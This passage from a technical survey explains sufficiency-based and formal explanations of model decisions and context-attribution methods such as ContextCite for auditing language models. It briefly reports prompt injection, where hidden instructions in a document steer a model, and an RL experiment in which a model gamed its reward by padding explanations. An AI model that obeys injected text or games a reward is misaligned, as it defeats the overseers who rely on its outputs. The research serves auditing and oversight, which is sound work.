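The order in which the units are tested affects how useful the result is. On images of handwritten digits, the researchers first tried to free pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanation consisted mostly of the bottom of the image because the algorithm reached those pixels last. It was logically correct but gave little idea of why the network classified the image as a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different, equally valid explanation.

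### What would have to change

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of units that can alter the decision when changed while everything else stays fixed. In the payment example, these sets are {A} and {B, C}, because removing either set from the full description removes the flag.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that either family of explanations determines the other. A *hitting set* for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. A set that hits both {A} and {B, C} must contain A and either B or C, so the minimal hitting sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are the prime-implicant explanations. A set that hits both {A, B} and {A, C} must contain either A or both B and C, so the minimal hitting sets are the original {A} and {B, C}.

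A set of units guarantees the decision exactly when it shares at least one unit with every contrastive set. To prove this, first suppose a set guarantees the decision but shares no unit with some contrastive set. Some change to that contrastive set would then alter the decision while the first set stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. Conversely, suppose a set shares a unit with every contrastive set but doesn't guarantee the decision. Some change to the units outside the set would then alter the decision, and the changed units would include a contrastive set that shares no unit with the first set, which contradicts the assumption.

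{A} and {B, C} were also the minimal sufficient sets under deletion, but this match is a coincidence. The threshold of 2 is half of the total of 4 points, so a set reaches it exactly when the remaining sentences do not. If a flag required 2.8 points, {A} and {B, C} would still be the minimal sufficient sets under deletion, but removing any one of A, B and C would remove the flag, so the only prime-implicant explanation would be {A, B, C}.

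This duality can reveal missing explanations. In one of the paper's examples, a decision tree predicts that a user will read an item that is short, starts a new thread and has a known author. The paper gives "short and new thread" as the only prime-implicant explanation, found by inspecting the tree. But there are two contrastive sets, one containing only the length and the other containing the thread and the author, so "short and known author" must also be an explanation. The paper's formula for the tree confirms this.

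It also helps a tester find the smallest explanation. The 2018 algorithm starts with the empty set, which doesn't guarantee the decision, so the solver returns a counterexample. If that counterexample is the payment without sentence A, any explanation must include A. The next candidate, {A}, fails when B and C are both absent, so any explanation must also include B or C. The third candidate, {A, B}, has no counterexample, and no explanation can have fewer than two sentences because each needs A and at least one of B and C.

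A unit that belongs to every prime-implicant explanation, like A, can reverse the decision by itself. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to detect bias. In its example, a fictional applicant named Luna has passed an entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich town and has applied before. Her admission has four prime-implicant explanations, and all four include the rich town. Changing only her home town would lead to rejection. An auditor who received just one explanation would see the town listed but would not learn that it was indispensable.

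### Accepting a small risk of failure

Requiring a guarantee can make explanations very long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. A "yes" on the first feature adds 1,000 points, a "yes" on any other adds 1, and the model accepts an input with at least 1,250 points. If every feature is "yes", the smallest guaranteed explanation has 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if only the first is fixed at "yes" and coin flips decide the others, the total will be around 1,500, and the model accepts with a probability above 0.999999.

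δ-sufficiency allows for this by requiring only that the decision hold with probability at least δ. If each free sentence in the payment example is present or absent with equal probability, {A} preserves the flag in 7 of 8 cases, or 87.5%, and {B, C} in 3 of 4. At δ = 0.85, {A} is enough. At δ = 0.9, the tester needs {A, B} or {A, C}. The percentages depend on the coin flips, as the two companies with different rates of approval showed.

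The relaxation gives shorter explanations but makes the test non-monotone again. Fixing D as well as A lowers the probability from 87.5% to 75%, because D counts against a flag. With δ = 0.8, a procedure that tries to free the sentences one at a time in alphabetical order keeps A, frees B, keeps C because {A, D} reaches only 75%, and then frees D. Once D is free, C is no longer needed, since {A} alone passes, but the procedure has already kept C and returns {A, C}.

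Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem for models that add up points. They rank the features by how much each favours the decision, then fix them from the top until the probability is high enough. They prove that this gives the smallest set when every free feature is set by a fair coin flip. In the payment example, A comes first, then B and C in either order, then D. Calculating the probability exactly would take too long with many features, so the researchers estimate it from samples and let δ shift slightly. They argue that a rejected loan applicant won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or 94.9997%.

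### How hard the problem is

Finding the smallest sufficient set is already hard when the removal rule replaces units with fixed values. The table covers the cases where the free units can take any values or random ones. Subercaseaux and colleagues collect most of these results from earlier work.

| Model | A minimal guaranteed set | The smallest guaranteed set | The smallest δ-sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
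| Adds up points | fast | fast | hard exactly, fast if δ can shift slightly |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | one NP-hard check for each unit | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The problems in the last row get harder from left to right because each adds another layer of search. To check one candidate set, an algorithm must search the values of the free units for a combination that changes the decision. To find the smallest guaranteed set, it must also search for a set such that *every* combination of the other values preserves the decision. Problems of this "there is a set such that for all values" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, and the hardest of them would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. δ-sufficiency is harder still because it replaces "for all values" with a count of the combinations that preserve the decision.

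Non-monotonicity also makes minimal sets harder to find. For decision trees, finding a minimal guaranteed set is fast, but finding a minimal δ-sufficient set is NP-hard, even if it doesn't have to be the smallest one. Removing one unit at a time does not reliably find a minimal δ-sufficient set, and no fast alternative is known.

The obstacle does not arise if the explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets of units that determine the decision with high probability on average over all inputs. In the payment example, two random descriptions that agree on whether A is present get the same decision 78% of the time. If they also agree on D, this rises to 81%. Fixing D makes the outcome less certain for the payment under review, but knowing whether the director approved makes the outcome more certain on average.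 The average can never fall as units are added, so a fast algorithm can find a minimal set for any model, provided it takes the average over a fixed list of inputs. An auditor could use this set to learn which facts the screening generally depends on, but not why it flagged a particular payment.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The networks in the 2018 experiments had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On records with 9 to 32 features, the algorithm usually found a minimal explanation in under a second. Explanations contained about 60% of the features on average, and for some records the explanation had to include every feature. For 784-pixel images of two different digits, an explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the pixels. The search for the smallest explanation of an image never finished within an hour.

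*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports "no observable improvements since then" in explanations of this unrestricted kind for neural networks. Researchers have instead made the problem easier by letting each free unit vary only slightly. Standard *verifiers* already solve a closely related problem, since they check whether any small change to an input can alter a network's decision.

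Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the check by building a smaller network from the original. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the largest error this could cause, so the small network outputs a range of scores for each possible answer. If the lowest score for the predicted answer is above the highest score for every other answer, the set is sufficient for the original network too. If the predicted answer's range overlaps another, the algorithm looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If that doesn't settle whether the set is sufficient, the algorithm splits some merged neurons and checks again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

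This cut the average time to explain one decision from 208 to 122 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for a photo of a traffic sign, but both times are still long for a small network.

The same paper tested whether explanations from Anchors and SIS were sufficient under this definition:

| Images | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 22% |
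| Small photos of objects (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 17% | 6% |

At most a quarter of the explanations were sufficient, even though each free pixel could change by only 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The comparison is harsh on both methods, since neither is designed to guarantee sufficiency under the worst possible combination of changes. Anchors looks for features that preserve the decision with high probability when the others are replaced at random, and a combination that changes the decision could be so rare that random sampling would almost never find it. Still, the results show that passing such a sampling test is far from guaranteeing sufficiency.

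Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) found much the same for simpler models in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They checked Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. On two of five datasets, over 99% of its explanations failed for some possible input. Many such inputs may never occur in practice, but one counterexample is an ordinary animal. A model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The toad in the dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A guaranteed explanation for the pit viper needed six facts, including its tail and lack of legs.

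More recent work tries to free many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately and then freeing all those that pass isn't safe, because two units can be irrelevant individually but decisive together, as B and C are. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an upper limit on how far each pixel, if freed, could push the network towards another answer. They free a group of pixels if these limits add up to less than the current answer's lead.

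The payment model's margin is 2 points, since the total is 4 and the threshold is 2. Freeing B or C could lower the total by 1.5 points each, and freeing A could lower it by 3. Freeing D cannot lower it, because D's absence only favours a flag. The tester can therefore free B and D together, which could lower the total by 1.5, but not B and C, which could lower it by 3.

The earlier method VeriX+ uses binary search and an exact verifier to free groups of pixels. In the next table, FAME runs first and VeriX+ finishes the reduction, so the explanations in both columns are minimal.

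| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

FAME usually helped, although the explanations for one of the four networks became slightly longer. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods cannot yet handle such a network. FAME can prove that a set of pixels is sufficient for the network's decision, but some of those pixels may be unnecessary.

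The proof shows only that a free pixel's brightness can vary a little without affecting the decision. The network might still change its answer if the pixel were missing, so an overseer can't use the proof to learn what the model would do without a piece of evidence. Allowing larger changes makes the proof more informative but quickly lengthens the explanation. For the digits, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219.

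### Proofs about text

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) works with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. The method lets the embedding of each free word (one outside the set being tested) move either by a limited distance or anywhere within a box drawn around the embeddings of its nearest neighbours. The box contains many points that match no actual word, and the proof has to cover those too. The guarantee still holds for the real words in the box, but the explanation can be longer than necessary.

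With these limits, they found provably smallest explanations for small networks that judge the sentiment of texts of up to 100 words. They had to keep the limits tight. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", letting each embedding move by just 0.1 already made the entire review the smallest explanation. They expect that without limits, the whole text would be the only explanation in most cases.

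La Malfa and colleagues can also require an explanation to include or exclude certain words. If they require the words from an Anchors rule, their method finds the fewest extra words that turn the rule into a guarantee, much as adding B does for {A}. Excluding words tests for bias. If no explanation exists without the excluded words, changing only those words can alter the decision. The payment model passes this test for sentence C, the foreign bank account, because {A, B} guarantees the flag without it. If the auditor objects to both B and C, the model fails, because A and D alone do not produce a flag.

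There has been little progress on text since. Bassan and colleagues ran a small test on medical safety questions, from the only language dataset in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each input took about 0.7 seconds, but they changed an embedding of the whole sentence, so the explanations seem to consist of positions in a list of numbers, which a reader could not match to particular words.

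These methods are hard to use on large language models for three reasons. First, even a fairly small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which has about 4.2 million and already required 20 minutes per image. Second, language models multiply internal values together when they weigh one word against another, which doesn't fit the on/off equations that exact solvers rely on. Third, the methods need the model's weights, which an outside auditor often can't access.

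Another obstacle is that text is discrete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free positions allow about 10^47 different texts. A verifier can avoid listing them by drawing boxes around the embeddings, but it then also has to cover all the points in those boxes that don't correspond to any token.

The third obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power, because it makes little sense to require a language model's decision to hold for all other inputs. If the free part of the payment description could contain any text, it could include "The missing purchase order was an error and has since been found" or an instruction to approve everything. Almost any set of sentences could then lose its guarantee, and only the full description would be sufficient. What a proof can show therefore depends largely on which alternatives the tester allows. {A, B} is an explanation only because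 the tester allowed the other sentences to be either present or absent, with no other changes.

One way to avoid all three obstacles is to consider only a fixed list of inputs. Marques-Silva describes explanations based on samples of a model's behaviour, which need no access to its internals. A set is then sufficient if every listed input that shares its values gets the same decision. A company could apply this definition to its past payments, but the guarantee would cover only those payments. A set might also qualify merely because few past payments resembled the one under review.

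Even a formal guarantee can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Marques-Silva notes that researchers have found bugs in publicly available tools for logical explanations.

### Training a small model to find minimal reasons

A sufficiency checker can be exact when the decision comes from a short list of rules. Arunkumar and colleagues also used their nine-rule policy to test whether language models can learn to search for minimal sufficient reasons. The models had the same thirty turns of altered requests and sufficiency checks, and the checker's answers were always correct. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on worked solutions from the algorithm that frees one fact at a time and from the larger models Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, after filtering out the larger models' wrong answers.

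The table gives results for 64 requests. All the language models received the instruction to drop unnecessary facts.

| System | Answer was minimal and sufficient | Answer was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0% | 25% |
| After 148 solutions from larger models | 53% | 78% |
| After 148 solutions from the algorithm | 69% | 100% |
| After 2,000 solutions from the algorithm | 92% | 98% |
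| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 81% | 91% |
| Naming every fact whose change alone alters the decision | 52% | 52% |
| The algorithm itself | 100% | 100% |

Models trained on the algorithm's solutions scored higher than those trained on solutions from the larger models. With 148 solutions, this was true in all three repetitions of the training, with scores ranging from 69% to 97% for the first group and from 36% to 53% for the second. The simple rule in the second-to-last row finds only facts that are individually necessary, so it fails when a decision is overdetermined. In the payment example, it would return {A}, which does not guarantee the decision.

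The algorithm's students had mostly learned a fixed routine of ten checks, one for each fact in the original policy, and they still made about ten on a policy with only three facts. On three public policies that the best student had not seen, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were minimal. Haiku was right in all 47 of these cases.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, using the exact checker to calculate the reward. They started from the student of the larger models, and its accuracy rose only from 53% to 56%. It stopped trying altered requests and spent all thirty turns on sufficiency checks. In a second run, from another copy of that student, accuracy fell to 6%. With an earlier version of the reward that put more weight on sufficiency, the model learned to add unnecessary facts, and the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% while the reward went up. The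 checker made no mistakes, so the problem was how the reward was designed. Anyone who trains a model to give sufficient explanations should expect the same padding unless the reward penalizes extra facts enough to matter.

This task doesn't need a language model, since the algorithm solves it perfectly in ten checks. The more useful lesson for an overseer may be about system design. If a short list of rules makes the final decision to allow or block an agent's action, a computer can prove which facts forced that decision, however large the model that proposed the action. The proof assumes those facts are correct, so if another model had wrongly labelled a file as free of personal data, the explanation would contain the same mistake.

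## Finding the sufficient parts of a long context

A language model that can read a 300-page contract is far too large for formal proofs, and it usually outputs prose instead of a label. To find which pages were enough for an answer, a tester has to rerun the model on parts of the context.

To explain part of a generated response, such as one sentence, the tester removes some of the context, keeps the response text before that part, and measures how probable the part still is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the removable units of context *sources*. Most of their sources are sentences, but they can also be paragraphs or whole documents.

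### Causes and supporting evidence

A drop in probability shows that the missing sources helped cause the sentence, but not that they support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for causes *contributive* attribution and the search for support *corroborative* attribution. A source sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it. A source can also support a statement without causing it, as when a briefing mentions that Paris is the capital of France and the model repeats this but would probably have written it anyway.

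An overseer can combine the two. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the sources that had caused each of Llama 3 8B's answers, then asked the same model whether the answer followed from those sources. This identified correct answers substantially better than asking the model to check each answer against the whole context.

### ContextCite step by step

Their method, ContextCite, tries a few dozen subsets of the sources and uses the results to predict what the model would do with any other subset:

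1. Draw a random subset, keeping each source with probability one half.
2. Run the model on it and record the probability p of the original statement.
3. Convert p to its *logit*, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit.
4. Repeat with new subsets. In the experiments, 32 were enough.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sources present.
6. Use each source's weight in the formula as its score.

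With d sources, the formula is:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, wᵢ is its weight, and b is the prediction for an empty context. To find the weights, ContextCite uses LASSO, a standard method that minimises the following sum:

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalises large weights, and sources with little effect end up with a weight of exactly zero.

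Logits are easier to predict this way than probabilities. Adding sentence A raises the logit of a flag by 3, whether the payment description is empty or already contains sentences B and C. The probability of a flag rises by 0.61 in the first case but by only 0.25 in the second, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The payment model's logit is its total points minus 2, so the fit should recover the points. The logit is −2 with no sentences, 1 with A alone, −0.5 with B or C alone, and −4 with D alone. Subtracting the −2 for the empty description gives weights of 3 for A, 1.5 each for B and C, and −2 for D. The penalty pulls these slightly towards zero. With the λ that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used and all sixteen subsets as data, the weights would be 2.96, 1.46, 1.46 and −1.96.

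In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 ablations to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula described the model well.

Ordinary regression would need at least 98 runs of the model to find 98 weights. ContextCite can use fewer because most weights are close to zero. The number of runs it needs grows with k log d, where d is the total number of sources and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, going from 100 sources to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs. The runs still take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, but they can happen in parallel and can be reused to score every other statement in the response.

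Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the comprehensiveness score of the k highest-scoring sources, calculated with log probabilities. In the payment example, it is 2.45 for A and B together. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests predictions on new random subsets of the sources. The tester adds up the scores of the sources in each subset, then computes the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities. The payment model would get a perfect 1, because a higher total always means a higher probability.

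With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one source at a time. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, later measured LDS values of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on the same three datasets, using Llama 3 8B and two newer Qwen models. They caution that LDS favours ContextCite because the method is fitted to almost the same quantity. LDS was lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

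### From scores to a sufficient set

A ranking doesn't show how many sources are enough. To find a sufficient set, a tester can add sources from the highest score down until the formula predicts the original response, then run the real model on that set alone. If the model doesn't give the original response, the tester adds the next source and tries again.

For the payment, the formula starts at −2, which means the payment is not flagged. Adding A raises it to 1, above the threshold of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The tester reruns the model on A alone, gets a probability of 0.73, and reports {A}. For a sentence of prose, the tester could instead require its log-probability to stay within a fixed distance of the original value.

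The tester can also use the formula to search many sets without running the model. Any set whose weights total at least 2 should produce a flag, so {B, C} is a candidate, which the tester can confirm with one run. The backward search in SIS stopped before it reached that set.

Trinh and colleagues tested how well the top sources do by themselves. They used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages of context, and measured how much of the context's benefit the selected passages preserved:

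(accuracy with selected passages − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

They also measured how much of the benefit disappeared when they removed only the selected passages. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage alone, TracLLM combines similar scores with a search, and TokenShapley estimates the contribution of individual tokens.

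| Method | Benefit kept with top passage alone | Benefit lost without it | Benefit kept with top three alone | Benefit lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% | 78% | 19% |
| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% | 84% | 24% |
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% | 100% | 44% |

Keeping only TracLLM's top three passages preserved the entire benefit of all six, but removing those three lost less than half of it, presumably because the other three contained much of the same information. The comparison did not test three random passages, which might also do well because the researchers had selected all six for their relevance to the question.

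These percentages measure how often answers were correct, not how often they stayed the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions a second time using only the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest for its first answer, and the answers improved on average. They attribute this to irrelevant text, which sometimes causes the model to misinterpret a source it has correctly identified. A better answer is useful to a user, but for an audit it means that the selected sources were not sufficient for the *original* answer, which the irrelevant text had helped produce.

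The scores can also reveal an attack. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about twenty cases each. In one failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack.

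### When sources repeat one another

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. Suppose a report states a fact in several places, and the model's logit for repeating that fact is 3 if at least one copy is present and −3 if none is. Removing one copy at a time has no effect, so each gets a score of zero. Random ablation does better with two copies because it sometimes removes both, which gives each a weight of 3.

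With five copies, only one random subset in 32 omits all of them. Even with unlimited runs, each copy's weight would be 0.375, and the formula would predict a logit of 1.9 for an empty context, where the true value is −3, so the tester would conclude that no source is needed. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that no subset omits all five copies, in which case every weight is zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations to check the formula's predictions. This is sensible in general but may miss this error, because those ablations will also usually leave in a copy of the fact. Rerunning the model on the selected set catches the error, because the set is empty and the model does not repeat the fact.

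*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called RISE, which credits a source only for information that the rest of the context does not contain. The researchers compare it to asking three people for directions to a café. They argue that if the first two say to turn left and the third disagrees, the explanation for turning left should mainly credit the first person, because the second adds nothing new.

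RISE can't do this. By a corollary in the paper, two exact duplicates both get a score of zero, since each adds nothing when the other is present. In a test on 30 prompts with GPT-2, RISE also had the same average results as removing one unit at a time, probably because measuring what a source adds to the rest of a fixed prompt amounts to measuring the effect of removing it.

A sufficiency test handles duplicates better, because keeping any single copy preserves the response. A tester can also group passages with the same information and treat them as one unit, but must first notice the repetition.

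### When the model already knows the answer

A language model can also answer from knowledge it learned in training. If it would give the same answer with no context, the smallest sufficient set is empty, and every source can score near zero, even one that states the answer word for word.

To study this under controlled conditions, Trinh and colleagues trained a copy of each of three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each question, three of the six passages came from that collection and three from texts the copies had never seen. The researchers then compared how each attribution method ranked the passages for the original model and for its trained copy.

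The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where identical rankings score 1. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Scores generally fell after the training for the methods that measure changes in the response's probability.

Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has already learned its content. That requirement is reasonable for a method meant to find supporting evidence, but a method meant to find causes should give a low score to a passage the trained copy no longer needs. The main problem is that the score alone doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or just unnecessary for this model.

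They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. No method did noticeably better than guessing, and the best result was 52%. This test may be unfair to the methods, since a model can learn a text in training and still take the answer from the copy in its context.

The simplest remedy is to run the model without any context first. If the answer stays the same, finding that a passage is sufficient shows little, because any harmless passage would pass. If the answer changes, the no-context result is the baseline in the formula above.

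Another option is to *probe* the model's internal state. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. They tested whether each model could name a person or place mentioned in a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to rely on memory. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to get it from the passage. The classifiers learned to distinguish the two cases from the numbers inside the model as it wrote the answer.

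For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.66, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of this result. The probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. Brink and colleagues found that error rates rose by up to 70% when a model drew on the wrong kind of source.

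In each training example, the model could get the answer from only one source, either the context or its memory. Auditors will often face cases where both contain the answer, which makes a label of "context" or "memory" harder to interpret. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

*From Plausible to Actionable* generalizes this problem, arguing that removal tests are unsuitable for language models because a model may ignore the input and rely on prior knowledge. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after all sentiment words are removed, and they answer questions even when the input lacks the necessary information. They may also refuse to respond to unnatural text.

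The paper provides part of the reply. If a prediction stays the same when the words an explanation attributes it to are removed, that is evidence against the explanation. So if a removal test shows that a model ignores its input, an overseer would want to know. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have used the removed words originally and relied on other words only once they were gone.

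A tester should record refusals separately. If a model declines to judge a payment description because half of it is missing, that doesn't show that the missing half caused the flag. The paper also objects that such tests assume each part contributes independently. That objection applies to ContextCite's linear formula, but not to rerunning the model on a chosen set of parts, because the rerun includes any interactions within that set.

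### Influence through the model's own earlier text

Language models often write several steps before reaching a conclusion, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A test of what caused the second sentence may give no source a high score, because the first sentence stays in the input in every run and the model can work out the age from it without the document that gave the year of birth.

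Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It works in three steps:

1. Use any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.
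3. Multiply the influences along every path from the prompt to the conclusion, and add up the paths.

If M is the table of direct influences, the total influences are:

M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and each power of M covers paths with one more step.

Suppose the payment model first writes "This is a high-risk supplier" and then "Flag for review". The remark about risk depends 0.5 on prompt sentence B and 0.5 on C. The decision to flag depends 0.4 on sentence A and 0.6 on the remark. A method that counts only the prompt's direct influence on the decision would credit A alone. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the remark, so it gives A 0.4, and B and C 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 each.

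Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on mathematical word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured *coverage*, the share of necessary sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Compared with using only direct influence, CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%. The largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.46, so more than half of the necessary sentences still fell outside that range. Coverage is also partly a measure of plausibility, because it assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need.

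The removal tests are better evidence. The researchers removed sentences in order of importance, and the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE's ranking than with the direct ranking in all 80 reported comparisons across three datasets. They did not test whether the top sentences were sufficient by themselves.

The rescaling has side effects that matter to an overseer. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so the director's approval would disappear from the explanation of the flag. CAGE also makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1, so it attributes each sentence entirely to the text, even if the model relied mostly on what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz kept both rules because CAGE performed substantially worse without them.

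An auditor who only needs to explain the final decision can remove part of the context and have the model write the whole response again, including the intermediate steps, instead of tracing paths. If the year of birth is missing, the model can't write the first sentence correctly and so can't work out the age. This takes more computation than scoring a fixed response, and the auditor has to repeat it because the model may reason differently each time.

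### Reducing the number of runs

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which reduces the number of model runs by scoring paragraphs first and then dividing only the most important ones into sentences, phrases or words. For a document with 50 paragraphs of 10 sentences each, removing each sentence in turn takes 500 runs. Scoring the paragraphs takes 50, and scoring the sentences in the top three takes another 30. However, two paragraphs that repeat each other can both get low scores, in which case MExGen doesn't divide either of them.

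MExGen also works when a company provides only the model's text and not its probabilities. The model writes a new response to each reduced context, and the tester measures how similar that response is to the original response. Some similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on probabilities.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, go further and train a separate network to pick out the influential sentences, so that explaining a new response doesn't require running the original model. They first train a scoring network on the original model's prompts and responses. They then train the sentence-picking network so that the scoring network rates the chosen sentences as compatible with the response and the rest as incompatible.

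This resembles a test of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it uses the scorer instead of the language model to evaluate the result. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. It could suggest a candidate set quickly, but the tester would still have to run the language model to check whether the set is sufficient.

Computing *leave-one-out* scores, which measure the effect of removing each unit alone, normally takes n runs for a context with n units. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, from November 2026, proves that a number of runs independent of n can be enough. The method gives each unit a value from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully hidden from the model's attention). It then approximates the response's log-probability as a function of these values, using a Taylor series around the full context. The model's gradient gives the first-order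 terms exactly, and runs in random directions are used to estimate the higher-order terms.

To estimate every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, the method needs a number of runs on the order of:

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This is about 15 times a constant for ε = 0.1, and about 215 times the same constant for ε = 0.01. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes *stability*, which requires the higher-order terms of the series to shrink quickly.

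In a tiny experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about a heat-sensitive coating from 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank over the four orders the researchers measured, but they note that computing every score directly may be faster for 12 passages. Each run also calculates derivatives, which requires access to the model's weights.

The method is less promising for finding sufficient sets. Its series describes the model's behaviour near the full context, but a sufficiency test removes almost all of that context. The guarantee covers only removing single units, so it would not show that B and C together are sufficient.

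### How much recent text is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, ask the simpler question of how much of the most recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They define the *minimal context length* as the smallest number of final tokens from which the model predicts the actual next token with a probability at least 0.2 above that of its second choice. This sufficiency test considers only consecutive tokens at the end of the text, so there are few candidates to try.

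The researchers used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and six collections of documents, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They started with the last 32 tokens and added earlier tokens until the model's prediction was correct and confident. For texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases.

The sample favours easy predictions because it includes only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. Vakilian and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which required more context. It compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with its probabilities from the full text. With the tightest threshold, many of the shorter texts needed either very little context or nearly all of it.

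The result does not mean that 96 tokens are usually enough for a decision. Most tokens are routine, such as the end of a word or the "of" after "because", but a decision may depend on a single token whose evidence is hundreds of pages earlier. When the models answered questions about a story, the full text raised the probability of the correct answer's tokens much more than that of other tokens.

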